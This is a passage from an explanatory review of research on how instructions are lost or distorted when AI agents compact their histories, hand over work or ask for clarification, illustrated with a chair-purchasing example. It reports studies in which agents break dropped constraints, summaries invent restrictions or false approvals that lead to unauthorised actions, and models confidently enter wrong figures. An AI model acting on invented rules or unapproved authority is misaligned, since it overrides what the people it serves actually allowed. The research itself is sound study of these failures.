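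| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The average hides a large gap between models. The published figures for GPT-5.4-mini average about 50 percent, and those for everything else average about 6 percent. The second group includes two methods that keep almost nothing from the start of a long history and don't use a language model to write a summary.

OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, which helped in tool use and research but not in chat. Adding to Anthropic's prompt an explicit request to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention in chat from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B.

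The length of a history affects retention because summaries stay about the same size however long the history is. At 100,000 tokens, the summary was on average 1/182 the length of the original. In tool-use histories, retention reached about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew.

Instructions given later in the conversation survived more often. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, retention in tool use was 36 percent for a constraint in the first user message, 57 percent for one in the middle and 80 percent for one in the last. Halving the length of the history raised retention by 23 percentage points for the first position and by one point for the last. Wang and colleagues conclude that retention depends on the distance between the constraint and the request to summarise, which comes at the end.

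Repeating a constraint also improved retention, but most of the gain came within ten repetitions, and retention levelled off by about 30. Introducing the constraint as "important" raised retention from 24 to 38 percent in the same tool-use setting. A firm that restates its deposit rule shortly before compaction would probably do better than one that states it emphatically at the start, though firms usually can't tell when compaction is coming.

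The researchers tested compliance by letting gpt-oss-120b respond freely, with tools, in situations where six of the constraints applied. After compaction, it complied in 32 percent of the cases that could be judged, close to the 28 percent when it had never been given the constraint. It complied in 73 percent with the full history, and in nearly all when the constraint was repeated after the summary. So a long history weakens an instruction even without compaction, and compaction removes most of its remaining effect.

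### Constraints in real coding sessions

Real users' instructions seem to survive much more often. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 recorded sessions between people and a coding agent, each with at least one compaction. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, and a judge model checked the next summary for each one. The summaries kept about 81 percent of the constraints according to this judge, and 75.5 percent according to a second judge model from a different company.

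Summaries omitted feature requirements, which describe what to build, 6.2 percent of the time. They omitted process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, 35.9 percent of the time, and exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone, 36.8 percent of the time. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue, though incorrectly, without the process instructions and exclusions. If this pattern held, a summary of the chair order would probably keep "40 chairs" but would be much more likely to drop "ask before paying any deposit".

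Ordinary benchmark scores don't always reflect this kind of loss. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from scratch without copying it, going online or deriving the code from the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Yet for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting earlier and therefore more often made no measurable difference to the score. An agent can reread most of what it needs for such a task in its files, but the rules were only in the conversation.

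It is less clear how often a lost constraint leads to a violation. In the coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29 percent) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19 percent). On ProgramBench, they broke a rule in 0.6 percent of cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3 percent where it had not. Both differences could easily be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke rules, the violations began before the first compaction.

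This is consistent with the inbox experiment, where the user's request was about deletions and the agent had a deletion tool available. Many coding constraints never come up again, or an agent would follow them without being told. Whether an omission does harm depends heavily on how likely the remaining task is to lead the agent to the forbidden action.

### Why one study finds 17 percent and the other 81

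The difference is partly due to what counts as a constraint. More than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions were feature requirements, which are closer to the goal than to side constraints. Even without them, retention would be about 74 percent.

A bigger difference is that Wang and colleagues inserted their constraints into unrelated conversations. A summariser could reasonably treat a rule about metric units as unimportant in a discussion of somebody's code. The chat histories also consisted of about 128 separate conversations joined together, so an instruction from the first might not seem to apply to the last. By contrast, Salle and colleagues kept only constraints that still applied to the current task, and users could have stated them shortly before the compaction.

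Artificial histories can't be the whole explanation, because retention was also low for constraints that belonged there. Wang and colleagues tested 126 that came from real GitHub issues, in the unbroken records of agents working on those issues, and no method kept more than 28.6 percent. (The model they tested afterwards still chose the compliant answer at least 80 percent of the time, but they had no way to measure how often it would have done so without the constraint.)

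Model choice probably explains much of the rest. The coding sessions came from Claude Code, while most of the summarisers in the other study were smaller open-weight models. With the same prompt on ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary (83 percent retained), and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73 (9 percent retained). Codex compacted more often, and its later summaries drew on earlier ones, so the comparison exaggerates how much the models differ on a single summary.

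The judges also applied different standards. Wang and colleagues' judge required the summary to present the constraint as an instruction, while the other accepted a clear implication. The two judges in the coding study differed by only 5.5 points, but they had the same instructions, so the small gap doesn't show how much a stricter standard would change the results. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across both studies, and neither 17 nor 81 percent is a good estimate for a purchasing agent.

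### Instructions that nobody gave

A summary can also contain an invented rule or approval. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) describes a report by OpenAI that a model in training invented restrictions on its task when writing summaries, then followed them after the reset. Chu measured such inventions in synthetic office and programming tasks, each with a ledger of which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. After compaction, the agent saw only its summary and the system prompt.

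Two AI readers confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2 percent of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4 percent by gpt-oss-20b, and a false authorisation in 0.1 and 1.3 percent respectively. These figures are probably underestimates, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged, and two human readers who checked a sample confirmed such errors more often than the AI readers did.

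Chu then restored each task to the moment of compaction and reran it with neutral filler in place of the unsupported sentences. Replacing false authorisations reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, though Chu decided to pool the two sets of runs only after seeing the results. In a later set, unauthorised actions fell from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. In one task, an approver had agreed to rename a folder and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still listed the approval as given. The equivalent in the chair order would be a summary that still listed a deposit as approved after the firm had withdrawn its approval.

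The effect of invented restrictions was less certain. In the test Chu planned in advance, the agent asked for unnecessary or misdirected approval in 119 of 148 runs when these restrictions were replaced, compared with 126 when they were not (p = 0.58). A follow-up found a larger drop, from 121 to 106 of 156, but it depended on a few tasks. Many of these summaries were written after the agent had requested approval for the wrong target and been refused. Deleting the resulting rule did not tell the agent the right target, but stating the true permission stopped most of the requests.

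Preventing unsupported restrictions worked better. Chu replaced the system prompt's statement "Some actions need approval" with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the request need it. On tasks not used to develop the fix, the share of summaries containing unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent, and agents asked for required approvals about as often as before. The new sentence is safe only if every required approval is written down. If a firm checks large deposits by unwritten custom, its agents could stop asking useful questions about them.

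### Removing entries without a source

Compaction prompts often call for material that wasn't in the conversation. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 of these prompts from agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps, which the model has to work out for itself. The next agent can't easily tell these inferences from facts, as with guesses in a brief.

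They examined 26,881 entries in summaries written with OpenClaw's prompt during simulated app tasks. An automatic judge found no source for 17.9 percent of them in the tool outputs or the previous summary. The unsupported share was 3.4 percent for exact identifiers, 67.7 percent for open to-do items and 86.1 percent for pending user requests. These figures are much higher than Chu's, mainly because the user's request did not count as a source. Unsupported entries were still correct about as often as supported ones, at 90.6 and 92.2 percent.

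Min and Chen also traced failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. They excluded nine runs of a faulty task. In 29 of the remaining 35, the failing action carried out a specific summary entry. Tool outputs supported only four of these 29 entries and contradicted three; the other 22 had no support. In 15 runs, the entry had changed the meaning of the user's request. One user wanted to answer a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, and the agent also sent titles the friend hadn't asked for.

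That is 83 percent of the analysed failures, but this figure does not measure how often a bad entry causes a failure. In another task, one of three runs with the same misleading entry succeeded. The 35 failures also came from only ten task scenarios, and language models did the annotation.

One remedy, source-judged compaction, scores every entry in the summary and deletes those without a source before the agent sees it. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 64.3 to 73.2 percent, compared with 78.6 percent without compaction. It rose by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points in the three other combinations of model and benchmark.

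However, this filter could cause more user instructions to be lost. It removes most entries about pending user requests, which is reasonable in these tests because the original request stays visible. In a longer conversation, the firm's later messages might survive only in the summary, and the filter would have to treat them as sources too. Even with the request visible, the filter once deleted a correct note about who should receive a text message, and one of the two models then failed in two of three runs.

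### Keeping constraints in a separate list

Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, instead of the summariser to keep track of users' constraints. The model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a separate list. It also receives the assistant's previous message, so that it can interpret phrases like "do that going forward". When the conversation is compacted, the system attaches the list to the end of the summary.

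The list contained 90.3 percent of the inserted constraints in chat, 93.7 percent in tool use and 95.1 percent in research. Compliance rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent on questions with two possible answers. Reading one message at a time is easier than finding one sentence in 100,000 tokens, which probably explains most of the advantage over a better summary prompt.

The extractor caught action constraints least often, at 88.2 percent on average and 82.7 percent in chat. These constraints include rules about waiting for approval, where a mistake may be hardest to undo. The results cover only inserted constraints, not the ones from GitHub issues, and they don't measure how often the extractor turns a passing remark into a lasting rule.

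The list could also go out of date. The published procedure adds new constraints and skips duplicates, but it has no step for removing a constraint the user has revoked. If the firm raised its ceiling from $180 to $190, the list might contain both figures, or only the old one.

The definition of a lasting constraint is a more serious problem for the chair order. The extractor is prompted to keep only instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and to ignore instructions for the current task. The $180 ceiling and the ban on leather apply only to this order, so the extractor could follow its prompt correctly and leave both out. Keeping the user's messages word for word, as Min and Chen's set-up did for the first message, avoids having to decide which instructions to keep, but it takes up more space when there are hundreds of messages.

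## Passing on what an agent has learned from unfinished work

An agent partway through a job knows things nobody told it, such as which approaches have failed. Its successor may lack that knowledge even if every instruction survives, because the first agent either left it out of its handoff note or never worked it out. On a real task, an observer usually can't tell which happened. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the two causes by building 56 small text-based worlds whose rules agents had to discover for themselves.

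### Fifty-six worlds with hidden rules

In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The states of two of the lamps (off, dim, bright or blinking) indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one other move in between. If the agent doesn't complete the operation within three moves, everything stops. The agent reaches the goal by completing the operation four times. The screen shows no explanation of these rules, and the agent doesn't know the goal.

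Liu calls each attempt a life and scores it by the number of progress marks the agent reaches, from 0 to 5. The layout and starting values change between lives but the rules stay the same, so a correct rule always helps, while a memorised list of moves is almost useless. The rules of every world fit into 300 characters, so a short note can hold all the knowledge an agent needs. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 0.6 percent of lives without the rules and in 95.8 percent with them, which suggests that agents fail mostly because they lack this knowledge.

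The main comparison is between one agent that plays eight lives and remembers all of them, and a chain of eight agents that play one life each. Each agent in the chain leaves the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 marks with no information, 3.77 in the second half of the chain, and 4.41 in the same lives with full memory. Full memory added 2.45 marks, and the chain lost 0.64 of that gain, or 26 percent. Across the six models, this loss ranged from 19 to 48 percent. By its eighth life, a chain had progressed about as far as a single agent does in four lives, or in two and a half to three for two of the weaker models.

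### Compressing once and compressing repeatedly

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways: the agent changes between lives, a 300-character note replaces the full history, and each writer has seen only one life and the previous note. Liu ran two further chains to separate the effects of these differences. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in lives five to eight, in the ten worlds where its loss was largest. A record contains all the screens and actions of earlier lives, but not the agents' reasoning.

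| Set-up | What the next life starts with | What the writer of the note can read | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | 300-character note | Previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Chain with informed writers | 300-character note | Previous note and the record of every life | 3.47 |
| Chain with full records | The record of every earlier life | No note | 4.29 |
| Single agent | Its own memory | No note | 4.24 |

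Each row changes one thing, so the total loss splits into three parts:

4.24 − 1.65 = 1.82 (repeated compression) + 0.82 (one compression) − 0.05 (change of agent)

Changing the agent caused no loss. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one, and writing the notes from the full record instead recovered 70 percent of the loss. GPT-6 Astra recovered 82 percent this way, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record, recovered 40 percent.

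The two higher percentages are probably a little too high. Liu chose the ten worlds because the ordinary chain did badly there, and in some of them that may have been chance. On all 56 worlds, informed writers recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or 61 percent. GPT-6 Astra's fresh agents also outscored its single agent by about half a mark when they had the full record, which makes its total loss smaller and the recovered share larger. If we count only the two compression losses, repeated compression accounts for about 60 percent of Astra's loss. Repeated compression is still the largest part of the loss for both strong models.

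### Why better instructions did not help

The loss was larger in worlds that took longer to understand. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds that its single agent solved within two lives, and 1.01 marks in the 23 that it solved after the fourth life or never solved.

A separate model checked the notes against a list of each world's rules. If one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89 percent of cases. Zeng's relays similarly kept the facts in a finished brief. If a rule was missing, the next note added it only 14 percent of the time.

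Liu attributes the loss to observations that make sense only when compared with observations from other lives. An agent that has seen only one life has no reason to think they matter, so it leaves them out, and no later agent can make the comparison. This explanation fits the results well, and it implies that most of the loss was knowledge the writer didn't yet have, rather than knowledge it forgot to write down. But informed writers, who had all the information, still stated only 47 percent of the rules correctly in 12 mostly difficult worlds, compared with 24 percent in the ordinary chain, so some of the remaining loss may come from poor note-writing.

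Asking for a different kind of note changed little. With the usual 300 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with the plain request, 1.98 when told to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when told to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. With 1,500 characters, it scored 3.49 when told to mark what it had verified and record what it couldn't explain, and 3.83 without that instruction. Differences this small could be noise in ten worlds. The extra length clearly helped, probably because a longer note has room for observations that nobody understands yet. Going from 1,500 to 3,000 characters brought no further gain.

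### Rewriting the summary from the record

Agents that compact their history normally compress it repeatedly. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to compact their history, describes a standard design in which each later summary covers the previous summary and whatever has happened since. OpenClaw works this way too. Its prompt, which Min and Chen reproduce, tells the model to "re-distill" the old summary and prune stale details. In Min and Chen's runs, only about a fifth of the entries under decisions and to-dos were still there one summary later, whether or not the entries had a source. Many of those tasks were probably finished, and the count missed heavily reworded entries, so the figure does not measure how much was lost. It does show that a later agent has little time to notice that an early decision mattered.

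Occasionally, a rewrite deletes nearly all of an agent's notes. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that rewrote its accumulated notes after every task. In the single case they use to illustrate the problem, one rewrite shrank the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the model achieved without notes. They propose storing notes as separate items and using ordinary software to merge in additions, so that the model never rewrites the whole text. This should prevent such a collapse, but it can't recover an observation that was never stored as an item.

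Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary or, where that is impossible, writing a longer summary. The recommendation is well supported for histories as short as those in this experiment, where a life has at most 60 moves. In a long job, the record may no longer fit in the writer's context window. The writer would then need a larger window or a way to search the record, and Liu tested neither. Wang and colleagues also found that summaries of longer histories dropped more of the user's constraints. The experiment's worlds are artificial, so its percentages may not carry over to office work.

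### Taking over a half-finished programming task

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, studied a more realistic task, though with only one handoff. They took 75 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software faults and hidden tests check the result. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B started each problem, and they saved a copy of its files at up to three points: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 unfinished tasks.

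Every successor received the files and the original problem statement, so the instructions were intact. Some received nothing else, while others also got the predecessor's full log, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fields such as changed files, test results and remaining uncertainty. The table shows the median number of events (actions and tool results) successors needed and the share of tasks solved.

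| Received besides the problem and files | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Full log | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Free-form summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

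"Handoff debt" is the extra work of rediscovering what the predecessor knew. Without any history, successors reran tests and tried to infer why files had changed. The full log cut events by 57 to 59 percent and the notes cut them by 20 to 46 percent. The full log made the opening prompt about nine times as long as the notes did, but it still roughly halved the total number of prompt tokens because the successor had less to explore. (The totals leave out the cost of writing the notes.)

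The effects on completion were smaller and depended on the model. The full log significantly raised the solved rate for all three successors, but the notes did so only for Devstral. Devstral solved 17 more tasks with the free-form summary than with no history, but in 13 of those the predecessor's files were already correct and Devstral only had to avoid breaking them. The files were already correct in 61 of the 181 tasks overall. In the 110 tasks that still needed work, Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with none.

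The notes sometimes left out a test command or warning that mattered for the next edit. In one task, the structured notes did not make clear whether the fix had passed its tests. The successor given those notes failed, while the successors given the log or the free-form summary succeeded. Successors could also trust a predecessor's mistaken interpretation too much, although their prompt told them to treat handoff notes as history and the original task as the source of truth.

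Completion rates can fail to reflect this extra work. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Shuyu Liu (2026) deleted older turns from agents' histories during planning tasks. GPT-5.5 then made about three times as many calls to look up information (63.9 instead of 21.0), but its completion rate did not change significantly (85 percent instead of 80). In a second environment, where agents could observe the relevant facts directly, the same deletion caused no such increase. The amount of extra work a missing fact causes depends on how easily the successor can find it again.

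### Taking over a negotiation

None of these experiments involved bargaining, so applying their results to the chair order is an inference. Suppose several agents negotiate in turn with one seller, and each leaves a short note. The first asks for delivery by 3 March, and the seller quotes $194 per chair including delivery. The second accepts 7 March, and the seller lowers the quote to $187. The third keeps that date and presses for a lower price, but the seller refuses. It writes: "Seller came down to $187, then refused to move. Price seems firm."

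The fourth agent has the firm's complete message and knows that it can't pay more than $180, so it reports that no deal is possible. But the three exchanges together suggest that the seller charges for speed, and an agent that could see them might have offered to wait until 14 March. The successor can tell from the buyer's limits which deals it may accept, but to judge which deals the seller might accept, it needs to know the seller's earlier concessions and what the buyer gave in return for each. Without a record of its own side's earlier offers, it could also contradict a promise or make the same concession twice.

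A conclusion without the figures behind it is also hard to correct. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, led models to a wrong total for a list of purchases, then started a new session with only a note and told the model which subtotal was wrong. When the note contained only the wrong total, Llama-3.1-8B and Grok 4.3 never recovered the right one, which is true almost by definition. When it contained the quantities and prices instead, they recovered it at least 99 percent of the time. Both models declined to answer when the note was empty, but Grok 4.3 gave a wrong answer 57 percent of the time when the note contained the wrong total. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both cases, but when Kwon made the answer a required number field, they entered the wrong total from the note in 72 to 100 percent of trials.

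In the chair order, an agent might record another seller's offer of $172 plus $9 delivery only as "over the limit". If the firm later raises its limit to $185, the successor can't tell from the note that the offer now qualifies.

Rediscovery would probably also be harder than in programming. A coding agent can rerun a test and trust the result, but a negotiating agent would have to ask the seller what they had agreed, and the seller has an interest in the answer. It is safer to keep the correspondence word for word and show it to each new negotiating agent together with the firm's limits. A few dozen messages would easily fit in the agent's context. Each seller has already seen its own correspondence with the firm, so passing that on creates little new risk of a leak in the same negotiation. Passing on the earlier agents' private reasoning would be riskier, since it might mention the $180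 ceiling. Liu's records left such reasoning out, and fresh agents with the full record still did about as well as the agent that had played every life.

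## Asking for clarification or guessing silently

An agent with an incomplete brief can sometimes ask instead of guessing. For example, "by 14 March" could mean that the negotiating agent has to order the chairs by then or have them delivered by then. The agent has to notice the ambiguity, decide whether to ask, and then use the answer. Failing to ask accounts for 6.8 percent of the failure labels in Cemri and colleagues' dataset, but the label doesn't show which of these abilities the agent lacked.

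### Who can answer

The negotiating agent, like a subagent in Claude Code, may have no way to ask the firm. It might be able to ask the procurement agent, but that agent may not have the answer either, because its own brief omitted the detail or because it has compacted its history.

Asking the user differs from asking another agent because the user can supply information that no agent has. Another agent can supply only what it received or found out, and it may reply with a guess that looks like an answer. *MAC* (2025), a framework for multi-agent conversational systems, treats the choice of whether the supervisor or the specialist should question the user as a design decision. The specialist probably knows better what its task requires, while the supervisor has usually seen more of the conversation.

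### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. Guessing costs (1 − p)L on average. If a question always brings the right answer, asking costs c, so the agent should ask when

(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the agent is 70 percent sure that "by 14 March" refers to delivery, and a wrong guess would force the firm to rent chairs for $500. The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × $500, or $150. If a question costs $20 in staff time and delay, the agent should ask. It should guess only if it is more than 96 percent sure.

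*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule in words. It lists interruption, delay and lost trust as downsides of asking, and leaves the full calculation for future work. The hardest quantity to estimate is p. An agent that hasn't noticed the ambiguity behaves as if p were 1, so it never asks, however large the loss would be.

The calculation changes if the question has to climb three levels, from the negotiating agent through the procurement agent and the assistant to the firm. Suppose the longer delay raises c to $60. Two agents reword the question on the way up and the answer on the way down, which makes four rewrites. If each preserves the meaning with probability 0.95, the whole exchange succeeds with probability q = 0.95⁴, or about 0.815. If a garbled exchange always leads to the wrong action, the agent should ask only when

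(q − p)L > c

The left side is now about $57, so asking is no longer worth the $60 it costs. The agent should ask only if it is less than about 69 percent sure.

This result assumes that nobody notices the garbling. If the agent could recognise a useless answer and use its guess instead, asking would save q(1 − p)L, or about $122, well above $60. The intermediate agents could also forward the question and answer word for word. Zeng's strong relay copied short briefs almost perfectly, and with q close to 1 the saving returns to $150. A firm that wants useful questions from the bottom of a chain should therefore tell the other agents to forward them unchanged and to answer only from what the firm wrote.

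The rule doesn't apply to approvals the firm has reserved for itself. Since the firm wants its agents to ask before paying any deposit, the negotiating agent has to ask even if it is 99 percent sure the firm would agree.

### Noticing what is missing

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to different gaps in their instructions. They adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One was complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, ran every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for 20,160 runs in total. The table gives the percentages for five of the versions.

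| Instructions | Completed the task | Complied with all constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

When the constraint was omitted, agents finished the task as often as before but almost never complied with it. The evaluators applied rules that the agents had never seen, so the violations were not disobedience. The tasks also included tools that made violations easy, so the 4.7 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary office work. Still, the comparison shows that a completion rate is a poor way to detect an omitted constraint.

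Nobody replied when an agent asked a question, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result from the complete version. This raised the success rate by 24.1 points when the goal was missing and by 3.2 points when the constraint was missing. The compliance estimates imply that agents asked in only about 5 to 10 percent of runs with a missing constraint.

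An agent can't get far without a goal, but a purchase task that omits the deposit rule still looks complete, so the agent has little reason to ask about it. Salle and colleagues offered a similar explanation for what summaries omit. Clarifying questions are therefore a poor safeguard against omitted constraints, even in a model that asks good questions about other gaps.

A vague detail can be harder to notice than a missing one. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made confident wrong assumptions when a detail was replaced with a phrase such as "the file", while deleting the detail could make the gap more obvious. The AM-Bench results for goals are consistent with this. Agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one when nobody answered their questions, but in estimates that assume answers, they did better with the missing goal (36.6 percent success) than with the ambiguous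 one (31.6 percent). Agents may therefore ask fewer questions about a softened constraint than about an obviously incomplete brief.

Errors can also become harder to spot as they pass along a chain. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), researchers inserted 346 false statements into a four-stage pipeline. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, recognised 72.0 percent of them in the first stage's output and 50.9 percent in the last stage's. The negotiating agent is probably less able than the assistant to notice a mistake in the order, and it is also further from anyone who could correct it.

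A form with required fields can expose some missing details. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and a booking agent that assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. If the chatbot had to fill in a field for the departure airport, a blank would show that nobody had supplied one. This works only for details the form's designer thought of, and an agent could still enter a guess.

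### Deciding whether to ask

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether agents ask for clarification when, and only when, they should. They took 500 real software issues and had GPT-4o write a shorter version of each that left out important details. Agents received either version at random, with instructions that encouraged questions to different degrees. The table gives the percentage of complete issues on which agents asked a question (needless questions) and the percentage of shortened issues on which they didn't (missed questions).

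| Model | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, strong encouragement | Missed, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 44 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 81 | 36 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0 | 97 | 6 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30 | 31 | 4 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 57 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 clearly improved on both measures. Encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not it was complete, and made DeepSeek ask less. Qwen never asked. The count covers only the first three turns, so it misses later questions. However, the researchers say models rarely recover if they don't engage early.

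*LHAW* tested newer models. Pu and colleagues deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three benchmarks and ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the deletion mattered. They then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing details. An agent passed a task if it succeeded at least once in three attempts.

Asking more often did not reliably lead to more success. On tasks that involve choosing among many tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of attempts, and its pass rate rose from 42 to 74 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 asked in 73 percent, and its pass rate rose from 47 to 78 percent. On programming tasks, however, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of attempts and its pass rate rose from 69 to 91 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent and its pass rate stayed at 79 percent.

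How often a model asks for clarification also depends on the set-up. On office tasks in *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked in 87 percent of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in 32 percent. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which used tasks from the same office benchmark, the figures were 52, 23 and 0 percent. The two models that asked did so for the first time, on average, between 43 and 50 percent of the way through the job. By then, a negotiating agent might already have accepted an offer. A firm therefore has to measure the asking rate in its own system rather than rely on a published one.

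### Using the answer

A late answer to a clarifying question can help less than the same information in the original brief. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asked how long Jay would need to get ready for a snowball fight. Later turns revealed that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before receiving the melting rate has to revise that to five.

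Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by an average of 39 percent when models received an instruction in parts rather than all at once. Scores in good runs fell by only 16 percent, so the models could still do the tasks, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues attribute the drop to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and relying on those assumptions even after the user has supplied the facts. The two reasoning models in the test did no better, and their longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

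When the same pieces arrived together as a list in one message, performance was about 95 percent of the original, so splitting up the instruction had lost little information. Repeating all the pieces at the end of the conversation helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the pieces arrived one by one, 76.6 when the user restated them at the end, and 90.9 when it received the list in a fresh conversation. This suggests that, in a delegation chain, giving a corrected brief to a new agent is safer than sending the correction to one that has already started. The new negotiating agent would also need the correspondence with the seller, but not its predecessor's assumptions.

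These models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody told them that more information was coming. The simulated user also kept supplying information whether or not the model asked, so the experiment tests how models use new information but gives little evidence of whether they would seek it.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also measured how models use answers, in a test that required every agent to ask questions. With the shortened issue and the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89 percent of its success rate on complete issues. Llama 3.1 70B achieved 54 percent, partly because its questions were vague. Qwen 3 Coder asked where the faulty files were, got the answer and then searched for them anyway.

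### Questions between agents

*AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small model, called a clarifier, at every handoff. The clarifier reads the message and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. Its design is based on errors that annotators classified in 824 logs of multi-agent runs. They attributed 29.1 percent of the errors to missing information and 27.3 percent to unclear references, such as two agents using one name for different things. Most of the rest were wrong or badly formed results that a later agent accepted.

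The researchers first trained the clarifier to imitate a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results. The clarifier earned rewards for correct final answers and for questions that needed no follow-up. It received penalties for questions that did need follow-up and for asking too often. The tests covered mathematics, programming and general knowledge in four existing multi-agent frameworks, with GPT-4o-mini performing the tasks. A clarifier with four billion parameters raised average scores by 3.3 to 3.5 points, and GPT-5 in the same role raised them by 4.4 to 4.7. On one mathematics benchmark, the small clarifier added 8 percent to the running time and GPT-5 added 29 percent.

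These are useful gains for little overhead, but the test problems contained everything needed to solve them, so in principle another agent could answer any question the clarifier asked. If the firm's wish about deposits never reached the procurement agent, the clarifier could question every agent below that point and still not find it. In 82.5 percent of the cases of missing information, the clarifier asked one question and didn't ask again, but this doesn't show that the answer supplied what was missing.

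### Rejecting a message without asking

Some agents notice that something is wrong but have nobody to ask. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied what happens when models change an answer they have been given. They tested five models on mathematics and science questions, either in debates between three agents or with one agent reviewing its own answer. Across the 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method they analysed, 53 to 94 percent of the changed answers were wrong.

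"Detection" overstates what was measured, because any change of answer counted, whatever the reason. The agent was also usually revising its own earlier answer, not a brief from somebody else. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged, so a high share of wrong revisions doesn't mean that revising did harm. In debates on competition mathematics, 84 percent of GPT-4.1's revisions were wrong, yet accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

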